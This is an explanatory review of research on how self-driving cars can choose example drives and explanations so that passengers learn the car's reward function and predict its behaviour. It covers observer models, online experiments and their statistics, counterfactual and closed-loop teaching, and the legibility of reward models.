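The gradual, reward-based observer is mathematically equivalent to the maximum-entropy model that cars use to learn from people. With the factor λ included, that model makes the probability of a drive proportional to exp(λR(ξ)). For a given set of weights and a given scene, the score of the best drive, R(best), is a constant. Dividing every drive's value by exp(λR(best)) therefore leaves their relative probabilities unchanged:

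P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(λR(ξ)) ∝ exp(−λ × (R(best) − R(ξ)))

The difference in the last brackets is the number of points that the observed drive loses. When a car learns from a person, the same formula models the person as an imperfect driver, but here it models the person as an imperfect judge of a car that drives perfectly.

The equivalence is exact only if the probabilities of all possible drives add up to 1 for each candidate. Huang and colleagues skip this normalization because they found that it made little difference. In the merging example, however, including it lowers the final belief in c = 4 from 54% to 46%. A car with c = 2 prefers merging ahead more strongly than one with c = 4 does, so seeing the car merge ahead in the original scene now counts as better evidence for c = 2.

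### Setting the observer's limits

The results depend heavily on λ and τ. After the two merges, the gradual observer would be more than 99.9% sure of the true value with λ = 10, but only 28% sure with λ = 0.1. If τ is too large, nearly every drive fits nearly every candidate, and if it is too small, the observer behaves like the exact one and needs only a drive or two.

Huang and colleagues chose these values without measuring them in people. They reasoned that passengers can learn, but not perfectly, and so should benefit from several examples. For each model, they tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and kept the value that made the algorithm select the largest number of distinct examples, as long as belief in the true weights rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. This is a reasonable start, but it assumes that people need several examples.

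Huang and colleagues then generated a sequence of examples for each type of observer and tested each sequence on simulated observers of every type. The exact observer learned equally well from all the sequences, including one made of random scenes, while the other observers learned very little from the random sequence. How much a real passenger learns probably depends on which drives they see, so the researchers take this result as a sign that the exact model is wrong for people.

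The sequences for path-based observers also worked fairly well for the other types of observer, which is useful because a car doesn't know how a particular passenger learns. Elimination by path was the most successful model with real people, though the examples worked best once Huang and colleagues required them to cover every strategy.

### If passengers know that the car is teaching them

All these observers treat the drives as if the car had come across them by chance. An observer who knows that the car chose them can learn more. In the merging example, a car with c = 2 would have shown the tight gap first, because it is the only candidate that merges ahead there and the observer would have identified it immediately. An exact observer who knows this can rule out c = 2 as soon as the car shows the original scene, and is certain of c = 4 after one drive instead of two.

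Brown and Niekum used this idea in a learning algorithm that searches for a reward function under which the demonstrations would be both optimal and informative. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard Bayesian method. But the reasoning works only if the learner knows what other examples the teacher could have chosen, and a passenger is unlikely to know every scene the car could have shown.

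### What the method assumes

The method assumes the observer already knows which features matter. Huang and colleagues leave to future work how the car and passenger could agree on those features.

The method also assumes that the car always drives optimally under its reward function. Suppose a car with c = 4 misjudges a distance and merges behind in the original scene. The exact observer then permanently rules out c = 4, the true value. The gradual observer with λ = 1 only lowers its belief in c = 4 from 25% to 15%, and later drives can raise it again. People's tendency not to draw firm conclusions from one drive may therefore help when the car makes mistakes.

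Finally, the true weights must be among the candidates. If the observer considers only 2, 8 and 12, the two merges leave an exact observer with no candidates. The gradual observer ends up with 52% on c = 2 and 42% on c = 8, one too low and the other too high. The error is less harmful when a candidate is close to the true value. If the car's true c were 5, it would drive in both scenes as a car with c = 4 does, and an exact observer with the original four candidates would settle on 4. That observer would predict wrongly only in scenes with a flip point between 4 and 5.

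With a longer list of candidates, a near miss is more likely than a complete miss, but *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that computation grows in proportion to the list's length. Five features with ten possible values for each weight would already give 100,000 candidates. Cakmak and Lopes, like Brown and Niekum, instead use constraints, which need no list but assume a learner who never mistakes a slightly worse drive for the best one.

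## Do such examples help people predict the car?

In three online experiments, Huang and colleagues showed people example drives and then asked them to recognize the same car's driving in new scenes. Chosen examples helped more than random ones, but the difference was barely significant, and only when the examples also included every strategy the car uses.

### The simulator and the test

The drives came from the three-lane highway scenes described in the previous section, in which the self-driving car always starts in the middle lane. The researchers built the scenes by combining 2 goals for the self-driving car (merging right or continuing ahead) with 3 starting lanes, 16 starting distances and 13 starting speeds for the other car, and 17 ways it could then keep or change its speed. This gives 2 × 3 × 16 × 13 × 17 = 21,216 scenes.

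In two thirds of them, the other car is out of the way. The rest fall into three types, each with two possible strategies. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a dissertation that covers the same experiments, gives the number of each:

| Type of scene | Number | Where the other car starts | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3,536 | In the right lane, where the self-driving car has to go | Merge ahead, or merge behind |
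| Braking | 1,768 | In front, in the same lane | Stay behind, or change lanes and pass |
| Tailgating | 1,768 | Behind, in the same lane | Change lanes, or speed up to keep a safe distance |

All participants learned about the same car, which used the five features and weights from the first section. They watched its example drives one at a time and then saw six new scenes, one for each strategy. Each scene had four possible drives, two for each strategy, and participants picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated from 1 to 7 how closely each drive matched that style.

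Huang and colleagues chose this test because people can't write down a set of weights, and when asked to drive the way the car would, they tend to drive the way they normally do. To keep the four drives from looking too similar, the researchers used only wrong answers that scored well below the right one under the car's reward function. This makes the test easier than predicting what the car will do when its best options score almost the same.

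The main measure is a confidence score, which is the participant's confidence in the drive they picked, counted as positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score less if the participant was unsure. The score can range from −7 to 7, and a person who guesses averages below zero. For example, someone who guesses with a confidence of 4 every time is right a quarter of the time and averages 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 4 = −2.

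### Choosing drives for imperfect observers

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw the drives chosen for either the exact observer or one of the five approximate ones. The researchers excluded 30 people who could not say at the end what the car's two possible goals had been, which left 161, or about 27 per group.

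The best examples were those chosen for an observer who rules out any candidate set of weights that would have produced a clearly different path. Comparing drives by path worked best overall and comparing them by reward worked worst, but these differences were not statistically significant (p = .07). Whether the observer eliminated candidates or only lowered their probability made no detectable difference.

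Huang and colleagues suggest that people confuse drives that look alike, regardless of their scores. They also think people notice more than the strategy, because a car that merges behind another car with inches to spare makes a different impression from one that leaves plenty of room.

The examples chosen for most of the approximate observers were not much better than the single drive chosen for the exact observer. Those chosen for the best approximate observer led to significantly higher scores (p = .025). People in that group had also seen more drives, so the researchers checked whether the number of drives explained the result. They found almost no correlation between that number and the scores (r = .03). But this check counted every drive equally, even any that taught people little, so a larger number of informative drives might still help.

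A better test of the idea is whether people learn more from chosen drives than from random ones. The researchers recruited another 33 people, of whom 28 passed the attention check, and showed them eight drives from random scenes, as many as any other group had seen. On average, only two or three of eight random scenes would require the car to deal with the other vehicle.

The advantage of the best chosen examples over the random ones could easily have been due to chance (p = .23). The group that saw the exact observer's single drive seems to have done worse than the random group.

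### Seeing only one strategy

When Huang and colleagues looked at the answers more closely, they found that people usually did well on a test scene if they had seen an example of the strategy the car used there. People who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither. Someone who had watched the car merge ahead, but never behind, tended to think it would always merge ahead.

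To measure this, the researchers counted "helpful examples", meaning those that showed the right strategy for a given test scene. If there were none, they counted the examples of the opposite strategy as negative. Three merges ahead and no merges behind would count as 3 in the test scene where the car merges ahead, and as −3 in the one where it merges behind. The correlation between this count and the confidence scores was .83.

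That is a very strong correlation, but it probably exaggerates how well the count would predict one person's answers. Each data point is a group's average on one test scene, which hides the differences between people, and the researchers devised the count after seeing the results.

The test format also shows why one-sided examples help so little. Suppose a participant is convinced that the car always merges ahead but can't tell the two merge-ahead drives apart. They will be right half the time when the car merges ahead and never when it merges behind. Over both scenes, they will be right a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing, and they will probably be more confident in their wrong answers.

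Huang, Held and colleagues, in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, an earlier workshop paper, had already reported that coverage matters as well as the model of the observer. In the full study, they turned this into a rule for choosing examples. The car now looks for the set of drives that maximizes

belief in the true weights + ν × number of strategies shown

where ν (the Greek letter nu) is zero at first, so the car starts by choosing examples as before. When no further example would noticeably raise the observer's belief in the true weights, ν becomes positive, and the car adds examples of the strategies it has not yet shown. If several scenes would show a missing strategy, it takes the one from which the observer would learn most.

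The researchers tested this rule on two new groups with 63 people in total, of whom 53 passed the attention check. One group saw the examples chosen for the best approximate observer, plus whatever the rule added. The other saw eight random scenes, one for each of the six strategies and one for each of the two goals when the other car is out of the way. All the comparisons below favour the examples in the first column:

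| Examples | Compared with | p |
|---|---|---|
| Best approximate observer | Exact observer | .025 |
| Best approximate observer | Random | .23 |
| Random, covering every strategy | Random | .159 |
| Best approximate observer, covering every strategy | Random | .049 |

The group that saw chosen examples covering every strategy scored highest and was the only one to do significantly better than the group that saw random drives. Huang and colleagues conclude that a car should both use a good model of the observer and show every strategy.

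### How strong is the evidence?

The comparison with the exact observer is weaker evidence than its p-value of .025 suggests, because the researchers picked the best of five approximate observers after seeing how people did. Even if all five had been equally good, one would have come out on top by luck. A simple and rather strict correction multiplies the p-value by five, the number of comparisons, giving .125. However, the choice had some support from simulations run before anyone took the test, in which examples chosen for path-based observers had also worked most reliably.

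The comparison with random drives has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues compared three sets of examples with the random group, and correcting for the three comparisons would raise the p-value from .049 to about .15. They acknowledge that they did not make this correction.

They also argue that the model of the observer must be useful, because chosen examples significantly beat ordinary random ones (p = .049), while random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = .159). But quite similar differences can produce those two p-values. To show that the model adds something, they would have to compare the two groups that saw every strategy with each other, and they report no such test.

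The statistics on coverage seem to contain a misprint. Huang and colleagues report its effect across all four groups as F(1,107) = 1.82, p = .07. An F value compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and an F of 1.82 would give a p-value of about .18. If 1.82 is a t value, another common test statistic, then p = .07 is correct and F should be 3.31. Huang's dissertation repeats the original figures, so it doesn't show which number is wrong. Either way, the effect of coverage misses the usual threshold of .05.

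P-values also don't measure how well people could predict the car. The bar chart of average scores has a scale from −2.5 to 1.5. Someone who always gives a confidence of 5 would average 1.5 by choosing correctly 65% of the time, so even the best-taught group probably picked the wrong drive in about a third of the scenes or more.

Everyone in a group saw the same examples, so the comparison is with a single set of random drives. To avoid an unusually good or bad set, the researchers generated 1,000 of them, ranked them by how much the exact observer would learn, and took the one in the middle. This ranking may not have helped much. In the simulations, a random set made the exact observer certain of the true weights. If people saw that same set, at least half of the 1,000 sets must have tied for first, and they could have differed widely in what they taught a person.

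The experiment can't fully separate the quality of an observer model from chance in which drives it selected. The path-based examples, for instance, may have worked best because they happened to show more of the strategies on the test.

The participants also learned about only one car, which was not especially cautious. A very defensive car might be easier to learn if it nearly always gives way, or harder if its rare exceptions surprise people. The test gave every strategy one scene, which put participants who expected the car always to do the same thing at a disadvantage. On the road, if a car merges ahead in nine out of ten merges, a passenger who always expects it to do so will be right 90% of the time.

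Participants also didn't ride in a car. They watched a few videos and took the test in the same session, so the results don't show how long people remember what they learned or whether it makes a ride less alarming. In the test, they chose from four finished drives, but a real passenger has to form an expectation while the car is moving.

### Do people infer weights or copy what they saw?

If people worked out a car's weights perfectly, they would not need to see every strategy. Huang and colleagues therefore suspect that their observers, who only infer a reward function, leave out part of how people learn. They offer several explanations:

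- People may learn a pattern of action directly, such as "in this kind of scene, the car merges ahead", without asking what trade-off lies behind it.
- People may first guess which strategy the car will use, for which they need an example of each, and only then work out the details of the drive.
- People may infer a reward function, but a more complicated one, with more features than the car's or with different priorities in different scenes.

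Each of these could produce the coverage effect, and ordinary reasoning about weights could also produce it to some extent. In the example from the previous section, the observer starts with four equally likely values of c (2, 4, 8 and 12), and the true value is 4. Three of these values would make the car merge behind at the tight gap, so the observer gives that correct prediction a 75% probability. Then the car merges ahead in the original scene, which rules out 8 and 12 for an exact observer. Only one of the two remaining values, 4, would make the car merge behind at the tight gap, so the probability of the correct prediction drops to 50%. The observer now knows more about c but predicts the tight gap less well, as the participants did after seeing only the opposite strategy.

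The coverage effect alone therefore can't show that people copy. In a longer version of the study, published in *Autonomous Robots* in 2019, Huang and colleagues proposed a stronger model of human learning, which Huang also describes in the dissertation. It combines inference about weights with memory. The memory part uses the examples from scenes of the same type and gives zero probability to any strategy the person has never seen there. For each possible drive, the combined model takes the lower of the probabilities from inference and memory, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

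In this model, a person expects a drive only if both their idea of the weights and their memory of past drives make it plausible. Suppose someone has seen the car merge ahead several times and never behind. In a new merging scene, their idea of the weights makes merging behind 70% likely and merging ahead 30% likely, while their memory makes them 0% and 100% likely. The model takes the lower value for each option, which is 0% for behind and 30% for ahead, and rescales the two to add up to 100%, so the person is certain that the car will merge ahead.

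Huang compared each model's predictions with the participants' average ratings of the drives:

| Model of how people predict | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Weights only (five approximate observers) | .34 to .40 |
| Memory only | .40 |
| Weights and memory combined | .40 to .61 |

The combined model's range comes from varying which approximate observer it includes. At its best, the model accounts for about 37% of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 16% for memory alone. This supports the idea that people use both, but the researchers tested the model on the same answers that had suggested it, and they sorted the scenes and strategies into types by hand. The dissertation's description of the memory part also seems to contain an error. As described, the model multiplies by the distance between two drives of the same strategy, which would make a drive more likely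 the less it resembled the remembered one. Huang reports no new experiment in which a car used the combined model to choose its examples.

The idea that people guess the strategy first remains untested. The test could have provided some evidence, because each scene offered two drives per strategy, and someone who guesses the strategy correctly but not the details will pick the wrong one of the two. However, the confidence score does not distinguish this mistake from picking the wrong strategy.

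Which explanation is right matters a great deal for passengers, because someone who understands how much time a car will give up for space can apply this at a roundabout they have never seen. Memorizing what the car does in three types of highway scene wouldn't help them there. The test scenes were new, but they all belonged to the same three types as the informative examples, so the experiments show at most that people can predict a car in new variations of familiar situations.

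### When the car misjudges its observer

People may also watch for different things than the car assumes. Huang simulated observers who ignored either acceleration or turning but otherwise learned as before, and the teaching became much less effective. The observers who ignored acceleration believed the car's reward function left it out. A car with such a reward function would have driven differently in half of the example scenes and used a different strategy in 21% of them. Some of the drives therefore made no sense to these observers even under the right weights, so an exact observer would usually rule those weights out.

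For the observers who ignored acceleration, the examples chosen for elimination by path worked best, as they had with people. Huang takes this as a hint that the participants had overlooked acceleration too, which is easy to do in a video. Passengers in a moving car would feel it, so the best examples for them may differ from the best ones for people at a screen.

In the simulation, observers who considered an extra feature that the car ignored learned as well as before. But they counted as successful if they got the trade-offs between the car's own features right, whatever they believed about the extra one. A passenger who wrongly thinks that a car avoids turning could meet this standard and still mispredict some of its lane changes.

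How well the examples taught also depended on how readily observers draw conclusions. When Huang made the simulated observers half as ready to rule out or downgrade candidate weights, they ended up with almost no belief in the true weights, whichever examples they saw. When the observers were twice as ready, they learned well from most of the chosen sets. The researchers had not measured this readiness in people, so the value they assumed could easily be off by a factor of two.

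## Can the teaching be fitted to how people learn?

In the 2017 driving experiments, the researchers fixed the examples in advance, and everyone in a group saw the same ones. A human teacher would consider what the student already believes, ask questions along the way and go back over mistakes. Researchers have since tried all three methods with robots, but mostly in puzzles. Only one of their experiments involved driving, and its participants judged a simulated car on a screen.

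### Examples that contradict expectations

A drive changes a passenger's mind only if it differs from what they expected. Suppose a car with c = 4 merges ahead in the original merging scene, where the flip point is 6. A passenger who thought c was 10 expected it to merge behind and has to lower that estimate. One who thought c was 2 expected it to merge ahead and learns nothing, although their estimate is also wrong.

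Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a teaching method on this idea. A counterfactual here is the path the person expected the robot to take. In their example, a delivery robot loses 1 point for each move and 3 points for crossing mud. The robot first makes a detour of two extra moves to avoid some mud, so an observer learns that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two moves, but may think it is far larger. On the next map, the detour would take four extra moves. The observer expects the robot to go around again, but it drives straight through, which shows that the penalty for mud is at most the penalty for four moves.

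Older methods such as SCOT instead create comparisons by replacing the robot's move at each step with another one and letting the robot continue as well as it can from there. This produces some paths that nobody would expect, such as one that avoids the mud and then turns back into it. These methods can therefore overrate a demonstration that rules out only far-fetched alternatives, or underrate one that contradicts what the person had in mind.

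The counterfactual method works as follows:

1. It starts with the region of all the weights that the person might believe in.
2. It draws a sample of weights from this region and works out which path each of them would lead the person to expect on every available map.
3. It shows the demonstration that would shrink the region most.
4. It removes the weights that the demonstration rules out, draws a new sample from the rest, and repeats until no demonstration would teach the person anything more.

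Lee and colleagues draw new candidate reward functions each time, rather than keeping the same list throughout as the 2017 study does, and can make finer distinctions as the region shrinks. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also aims to avoid a fixed list that must contain the true reward function.

Lee and colleagues tested their method online with 216 people and analysed the results of 212. The participants learned about robots in three grid puzzles, none of which involved driving. One robot delivered packages, one crossed two kinds of tile, and one could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Participants knew which features mattered but not how much each one mattered. After five or seven demonstrations, they traced the path they expected the robot to take on six new maps, and a path counted as correct only if it was the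 best possible.

Counterfactual teaching made no significant difference overall (p = .49). On the hardest maps, participants taught this way got 44% right, compared with 37% for those taught with an older method (p = .048). But on the easiest maps they got only 83% right, compared with 90% (p = .002), and they found the demonstrations more demanding. If these figures carried over to traffic, the method would be worthwhile only where hard predictions were at least as common as easy ones.

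The loss on easy maps may have an avoidable cause. For half the participants, the demonstrations introduced the features gradually, for example by dealing with mud before recharging stations. The results for the four groups suggest that this mattered:

| Demonstrations | Correct on easy maps | Correct on hard maps |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, all features at once | 91% | 39% |
| Older method, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% |
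| Counterfactual, all features at once | 75% | 42% |
| Counterfactual, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% |

Only the people who got surprising demonstrations about all the features at once did badly on the easy maps, significantly worse than each of the other groups. They may have had to learn too much too quickly. However, introducing features gradually had no significant effect by itself, and in two of the puzzles the researchers had given these people slightly less informative demonstrations to keep the number of demonstrations equal. The group with the best results also reported the most mental effort.

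Lee and colleagues sorted the maps by difficulty by estimating how many of the weights a person might still consider possible would lead to the right prediction. Suppose a passenger has learned that c is between 3 and 6. If the flip point is 14, any value in that range gives the right prediction, but if it is 4.5, half the range gives the wrong one. The measure worked well. Participants got 86% of the easy maps right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. A car could use a similar measure to announce only the manoeuvres that its passenger is likely to predict wrongly.

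### Checking what the person has learned

The method above never checks whether its assumptions about the person are right. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds questions between the demonstrations and adapts the teaching to the answers.

Suppose a car with c = 4 shows a passenger how it merges ahead in the original scene, then asks what it would do in a scene with a flip point of 8. A passenger who answers "merge behind" evidently still believes that c is above 8. The car shows them the right answer, gives another example of the same trade-off and asks a similar question. If they get that wrong too, it keeps asking questions and correcting their answers, without further examples, until they answer correctly. It then moves on to the next lesson.

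Throughout the teaching, the program tracks many beliefs the person might hold about the weights. Like the gradual observer, it lowers the probability of beliefs that conflict with a demonstration or an answer instead of ruling them out. This lets it correct its estimate when an answer shows that the person missed something the program had treated as learned.

Lee and colleagues measure success by regret, which is how many points the predicted path loses to the robot's best path under the robot's own reward function. A wrong prediction therefore has a smaller regret when the two paths have similar scores. For the car with c = 4, merging ahead in the original scene scores −3.4 and merging behind scores −4.4, so a passenger who wrongly predicts that it will merge behind has a regret of 1. In heavier traffic, merging behind scores −8.4, and the same wrong prediction has a regret of 5.

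The experiment used the delivery and skateboard puzzles, which again involved no driving. The researchers analysed 204 of the 206 participants, in three equal groups. One group saw only demonstrations, another also answered questions and received corrections, and the third got the full method, with extra examples after mistakes. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave each group the same median number of demonstrations and questions combined, 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard.

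On new maps, average regret was 0.24 with the full method and 0.42 with demonstrations alone, a reduction of 43% (p = .027). Most of the improvement came from the harder skateboard puzzle, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. In the delivery puzzle, it fell from about 0.22 to 0.15, judging by the overall averages. The group that got questions and corrections but no extra examples had an average regret of 0.29. This did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so we can't tell how much the extra examples contributed.

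People taught with the full method did not feel they understood the robot any better than the others did (p = .41). In the skateboard puzzle, those who got questions without extra examples rated the teaching less usable than those who only watched demonstrations (2.64 compared with 3.21 out of 5). Some of them said they wanted more demonstrations. A car that quizzes its passengers without helping them might annoy them more than one that doesn't teach at all.

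### Learning from wrong answers

Schoolteachers sometimes show students a wrong solution and ask them to find the error, which seems to help them remember the material later. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, applied this to robots, using the same two grid puzzles with the delivery robot recast as a taxi for packages. All participants saw the same demonstrations, and the three groups differed only in the questions they answered in between:

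- The control group predicted the robot's path on a new map.
- The self-explanation group predicted the path and explained their reasoning in writing.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one.

For the wrong paths, Narayan used the most common mistakes from the earlier closed-loop experiment, so the paths reflected real misunderstandings. Thirty-nine people took a test immediately after the lessons, and 30 of them returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. Both tests measured the number of correct paths and the regret.

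The groups did not differ significantly on either test, or in how much their scores changed between tests. On average, the two groups that wrote explanations gave more correct answers on the later test than on the first, while the control group gave fewer. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but the evidence is very weak. Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group did not return, compared with two in each of the other groups, so the apparent improvement could partly reflect who dropped out. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and possibly 40.

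The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, much as in inverse reinforcement learning, and only two mostly copied what they had seen. The 15 also predicted better than most of the others. But asking people to justify each prediction may encourage them to look for reasons, and passengers normally don't have to explain anything.

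### Inferring goals or imitating

The 2017 experiments did not settle whether people infer a car's priorities or copy what they have seen it do. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two directly. In its model of imitation, people look for the most similar situations they have seen and expect the same action.

An imitator learns best from examples spread across the situations that will come up, while a person who infers goals learns best from examples that show trade-offs. In computer simulations, examples chosen for one kind of learner usually worked badly for the other.

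Lage and colleagues then gave 147 people one of the two kinds of summary and asked them to predict nine further actions. About half the participants saw a program that chose HIV treatments, with the disease and drugs disguised under other names. The rest saw a program that moved across a grid of coloured tiles, so neither task involved driving.

In the medical task, 78% of people described imitating the examples, and one person described inferring a goal. They got 45% of the predictions right with examples chosen for imitators and 33% with examples chosen for goal inference, compared with 25% for guessing. In the grid task, 27% described inferring goals and 15% described imitating, while the other answers were too vague to classify. How the examples were chosen made no difference there, but people who inferred goals got 66% right and those who imitated got 27%.

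Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate when a task is unfamiliar. Most passengers know traffic well, so they would be more likely to infer a car's goals. But the coverage effect in the 2017 driving experiments could be a sign of imitation, and it is hard to detect automatically whether a passenger is imitating or inferring goals. This is another reason to show passengers every strategy as well as the drives that reveal trade-offs.

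People also considered things that did not influence the program. Some participants in the grid task thought the program was heading for the middle of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours mattered.

### Showing the moments that matter

Another approach picks out moments when the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome, which requires no model of how people learn. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) call these moments critical states in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. One of their definitions counts a state as critical if the long-term value of the best action exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. For example, a self-driving car is in a critical state when the vehicle ahead brakes hard and it has to slow down, but not when it can steer slightly left or right on an empty highway without consequence.

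In a preliminary experiment, 72 people said when they would take over from a computer player in the video game Pong. Participants took over more often after seeing the player make a wrong move at a critical moment. Mistakes about which moments were critical had much less effect.

In their main experiment, sixty people judged two programs that steered a car past slower traffic in a top-down highway simulator. One program had trained for 10,000 rounds, while the other had trained for only 3,000 and failed in some simple situations. Depending on their group, participants saw ten critical situations, random situations, or one minute of ordinary driving from each program. To avoid repetition, the researchers sorted the critical situations into ten clusters and showed one from each. Participants then rated their trust and said how likely they would be to take control in various traffic situations.

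People who had seen critical situations were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse program than from the better one (p = .001), while the other two groups did not distinguish between them. The trust ratings showed the same pattern but were not significant. Seeing critical situations also made people more willing to leave either program in control. This is worrying because even the better program crashed about once every 700 time steps, although many of these crashes were unavoidable for a car that could only steer.

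*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses a similar measure, the gap between the best and the worst action, to choose short clips of a program playing Pac-Man. In the first experiment, 40 people watched clips of two players and chose which one should play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better player were about 12 times as high with the highlights as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, more varied highlights helped further when the players were close in ability. People's confidence poorly predicted how well they chose.

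These participants all judged how good a program was, and none had to predict what it would do. But the moments that reveal competence are often useless for teaching a driving style. For the car with c = 4, the better option scores 0.5 points above the average of the two options in the original merging scene and 2.5 points above it in heavier traffic. A program that selects critical moments would therefore show the heavier traffic, where cars with c = 2 and c = 12 behave alike, and leave out the close decisions that reveal a car's style.

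### Teaching a passenger on a real trip

The closed-loop experiment needed 11 to 22 demonstrations and questions to teach people about robots whose reward functions had only three features. Participants were paid to concentrate, saw the whole map from above and knew which features mattered. A robotaxi passenger has a few minutes, a partial view of the road and no particular reason to study the car. The car's reward function may also have many more features.

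The car also can't choose the traffic on the road. A short trip may not include a merge that reveals how the car drives, and the car shouldn't create one to teach the passenger. Watching whatever comes up is a poor substitute for chosen examples. In Amir and Amir's experiment, the clips from the start of the game, which were meant to imitate someone who watches until they run out of time, were the least useful. In the comparison that should have been easiest, they misled people, apparently because the stronger player took more risks early on.

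A company could avoid this problem by showing a few simulated drives in its app while the customer waits for the car. The company could then choose the scenes and include a question or two, but the customer would not feel the braking. During the trip, the car could instead point out the occasional manoeuvre that a new passenger would probably mispredict. These experiments did not test either idea with passengers.

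The counterfactual method also assumes that the passenger saw each demonstration, and it updates its estimate of their beliefs accordingly. If the passenger was reading a phone instead, the car will overestimate what they know and move on too soon. Asking questions would reveal this, but few passengers will want to be tested during a ride. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) lists measuring a person's understanding of a robot in real time among the field's open problems.

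Teaching suits regular customers better than people taking a single ride, since cars that run the same software should drive alike and lessons could continue from one trip to the next. But the lessons are useful only if people remember them, and of these experiments only Narayan's small one tested people again on a later day. The company may also change the software between trips. If an update raised c from 4 to 8, the car would start merging behind in the original scene, and the passengers who had learned its old style best would be the most confident in the wrong prediction.

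## What makes a reward model legible to passengers?

A reward model is legible if passengers can understand it well enough to predict what the car will do in situations they have not seen. Good teaching can't make up for a reward function that is too complicated to learn, so designers also have to think about the function itself.

### Reading the weights or predicting the car

A passenger might read a car's weights off a screen, understand the trade-offs behind them, or predict what the car will do. One ability doesn't guarantee another. Someone could memorize the five weights from the 2017 experiments and still not know whether the car would merge ahead of a truck, while a regular passenger might predict the merge from experience without knowing that the car has weights.

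Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, give several reasons why showing people the weights may not help. There may be too many features to think about at once, or the features may mean nothing to people, as often happens when a neural network has learned them. Even people who understand every weight may be unable to work out the best plan. Sanneman and Shah propose four tests of what people have understood:

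| Test | What people do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describe what the robot considers and how much each factor matters | Overlap with the true features and their ranking |
| Feature selection | Pick the relevant features from a list and give them weights | Overlap with the true features and their ranking |
| Preference | Choose the best of several trajectories | Share of correct choices |
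| Best demonstration | Show the trajectory they think is best | Based on the points lost compared with the robot's best trajectory |

Free response and feature selection measure knowledge of the weights, while the preference and demonstration tests measure whether people can predict the robot's behavior. Someone can get a perfect score on the weights and still predict badly, because the overlap score depends only on which features matter more than others. In the merging example, cars with c = 4 and c = 10 both give closeness a larger weight than delay. A passenger who knows this ranking gets a perfect score for either car, but the two cars merge differently in the original scene.

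The demonstration score also needs adjusting for driving. It divides the regret (the lost points) by the robot's best score and subtracts the result from 1, which works only if scores are positive. The car with c = 4 has a best score of −3.4 in the original merging scene, so a wrong prediction gets 1.29, while a correct one gets only 1. Most driving features are penalties, so using the regret directly would be safer.

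### Explaining rewards in numbers and words

Showing passengers the numbers in a reward function can still be useful. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many kinds of explanation for reward functions of varying complexity. Direct information about the reward function worked well at every level of complexity, although people needed more mental effort when given all or nearly all of it. The next best approach was abstraction, which combines several features into a broader one and reduced the effort when the reward function was complex. For example, an explanation might combine a car's distances from the vehicles ahead, behind and alongside into a single feature, the space around the car. The study used several assessments of understanding, and direct information probably helps most with those that test knowledge of the weights.

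Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated abstractions automatically by looking for the description Z that maximizes

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

Here X is the list of features, Y is the reward, and I measures in bits how much the description reveals about each. A larger β gives a simpler description that leaves out more about the reward. Sanneman and colleagues tested such descriptions in two tasks, moving across a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both, more complex descriptions took people more effort, and people knew more about the features when the description captured the reward more accurately. But accuracy was significantly related to how well they understood the resulting behaviour in the grid task but not in the colour task. An explanation can apparently teach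 people about a reward function without helping them understand the behaviour it produces. The researchers suspect that the pictures in the colour task were too complicated.

Another option is to explain individual decisions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested two aids with 124 people who watched a program play a simple strategy game. One highlighted the parts of the game that most influenced the program, and the other showed in bars how much of each type of reward the program predicted. Only people who had both aids understood the program significantly better than people who had neither.

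For the car with c = 4, such bars would show −2.4 for closeness and −1 for delay if it merges ahead, and −0.4 for closeness and −4 for delay if it merges behind. A passenger could see that the car gives up some space to save time, without needing to know what c is.

A counterfactual explanation, which tells people what would have changed the decision, could be even more useful. The same car could explain that it would have merged behind if waiting had added less than 2 seconds. The passenger would then know the threshold for that decision and could apply it to the next merge. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation for people working with a computer program, and found counterfactual explanations helpful and confidence scores inadequate. It did not test explanations of reward functions.

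Passengers need to predict what the car will do. Understanding its trade-offs helps them do this on unfamiliar roads, while the exact weights are mainly useful to engineers. A test of legibility should therefore have people predict the car's behavior in new scenes, including some in which its best options score almost the same.

### Legible motion

Roboticists also use the word "legible" for individual movements. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently tell what its goal is, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

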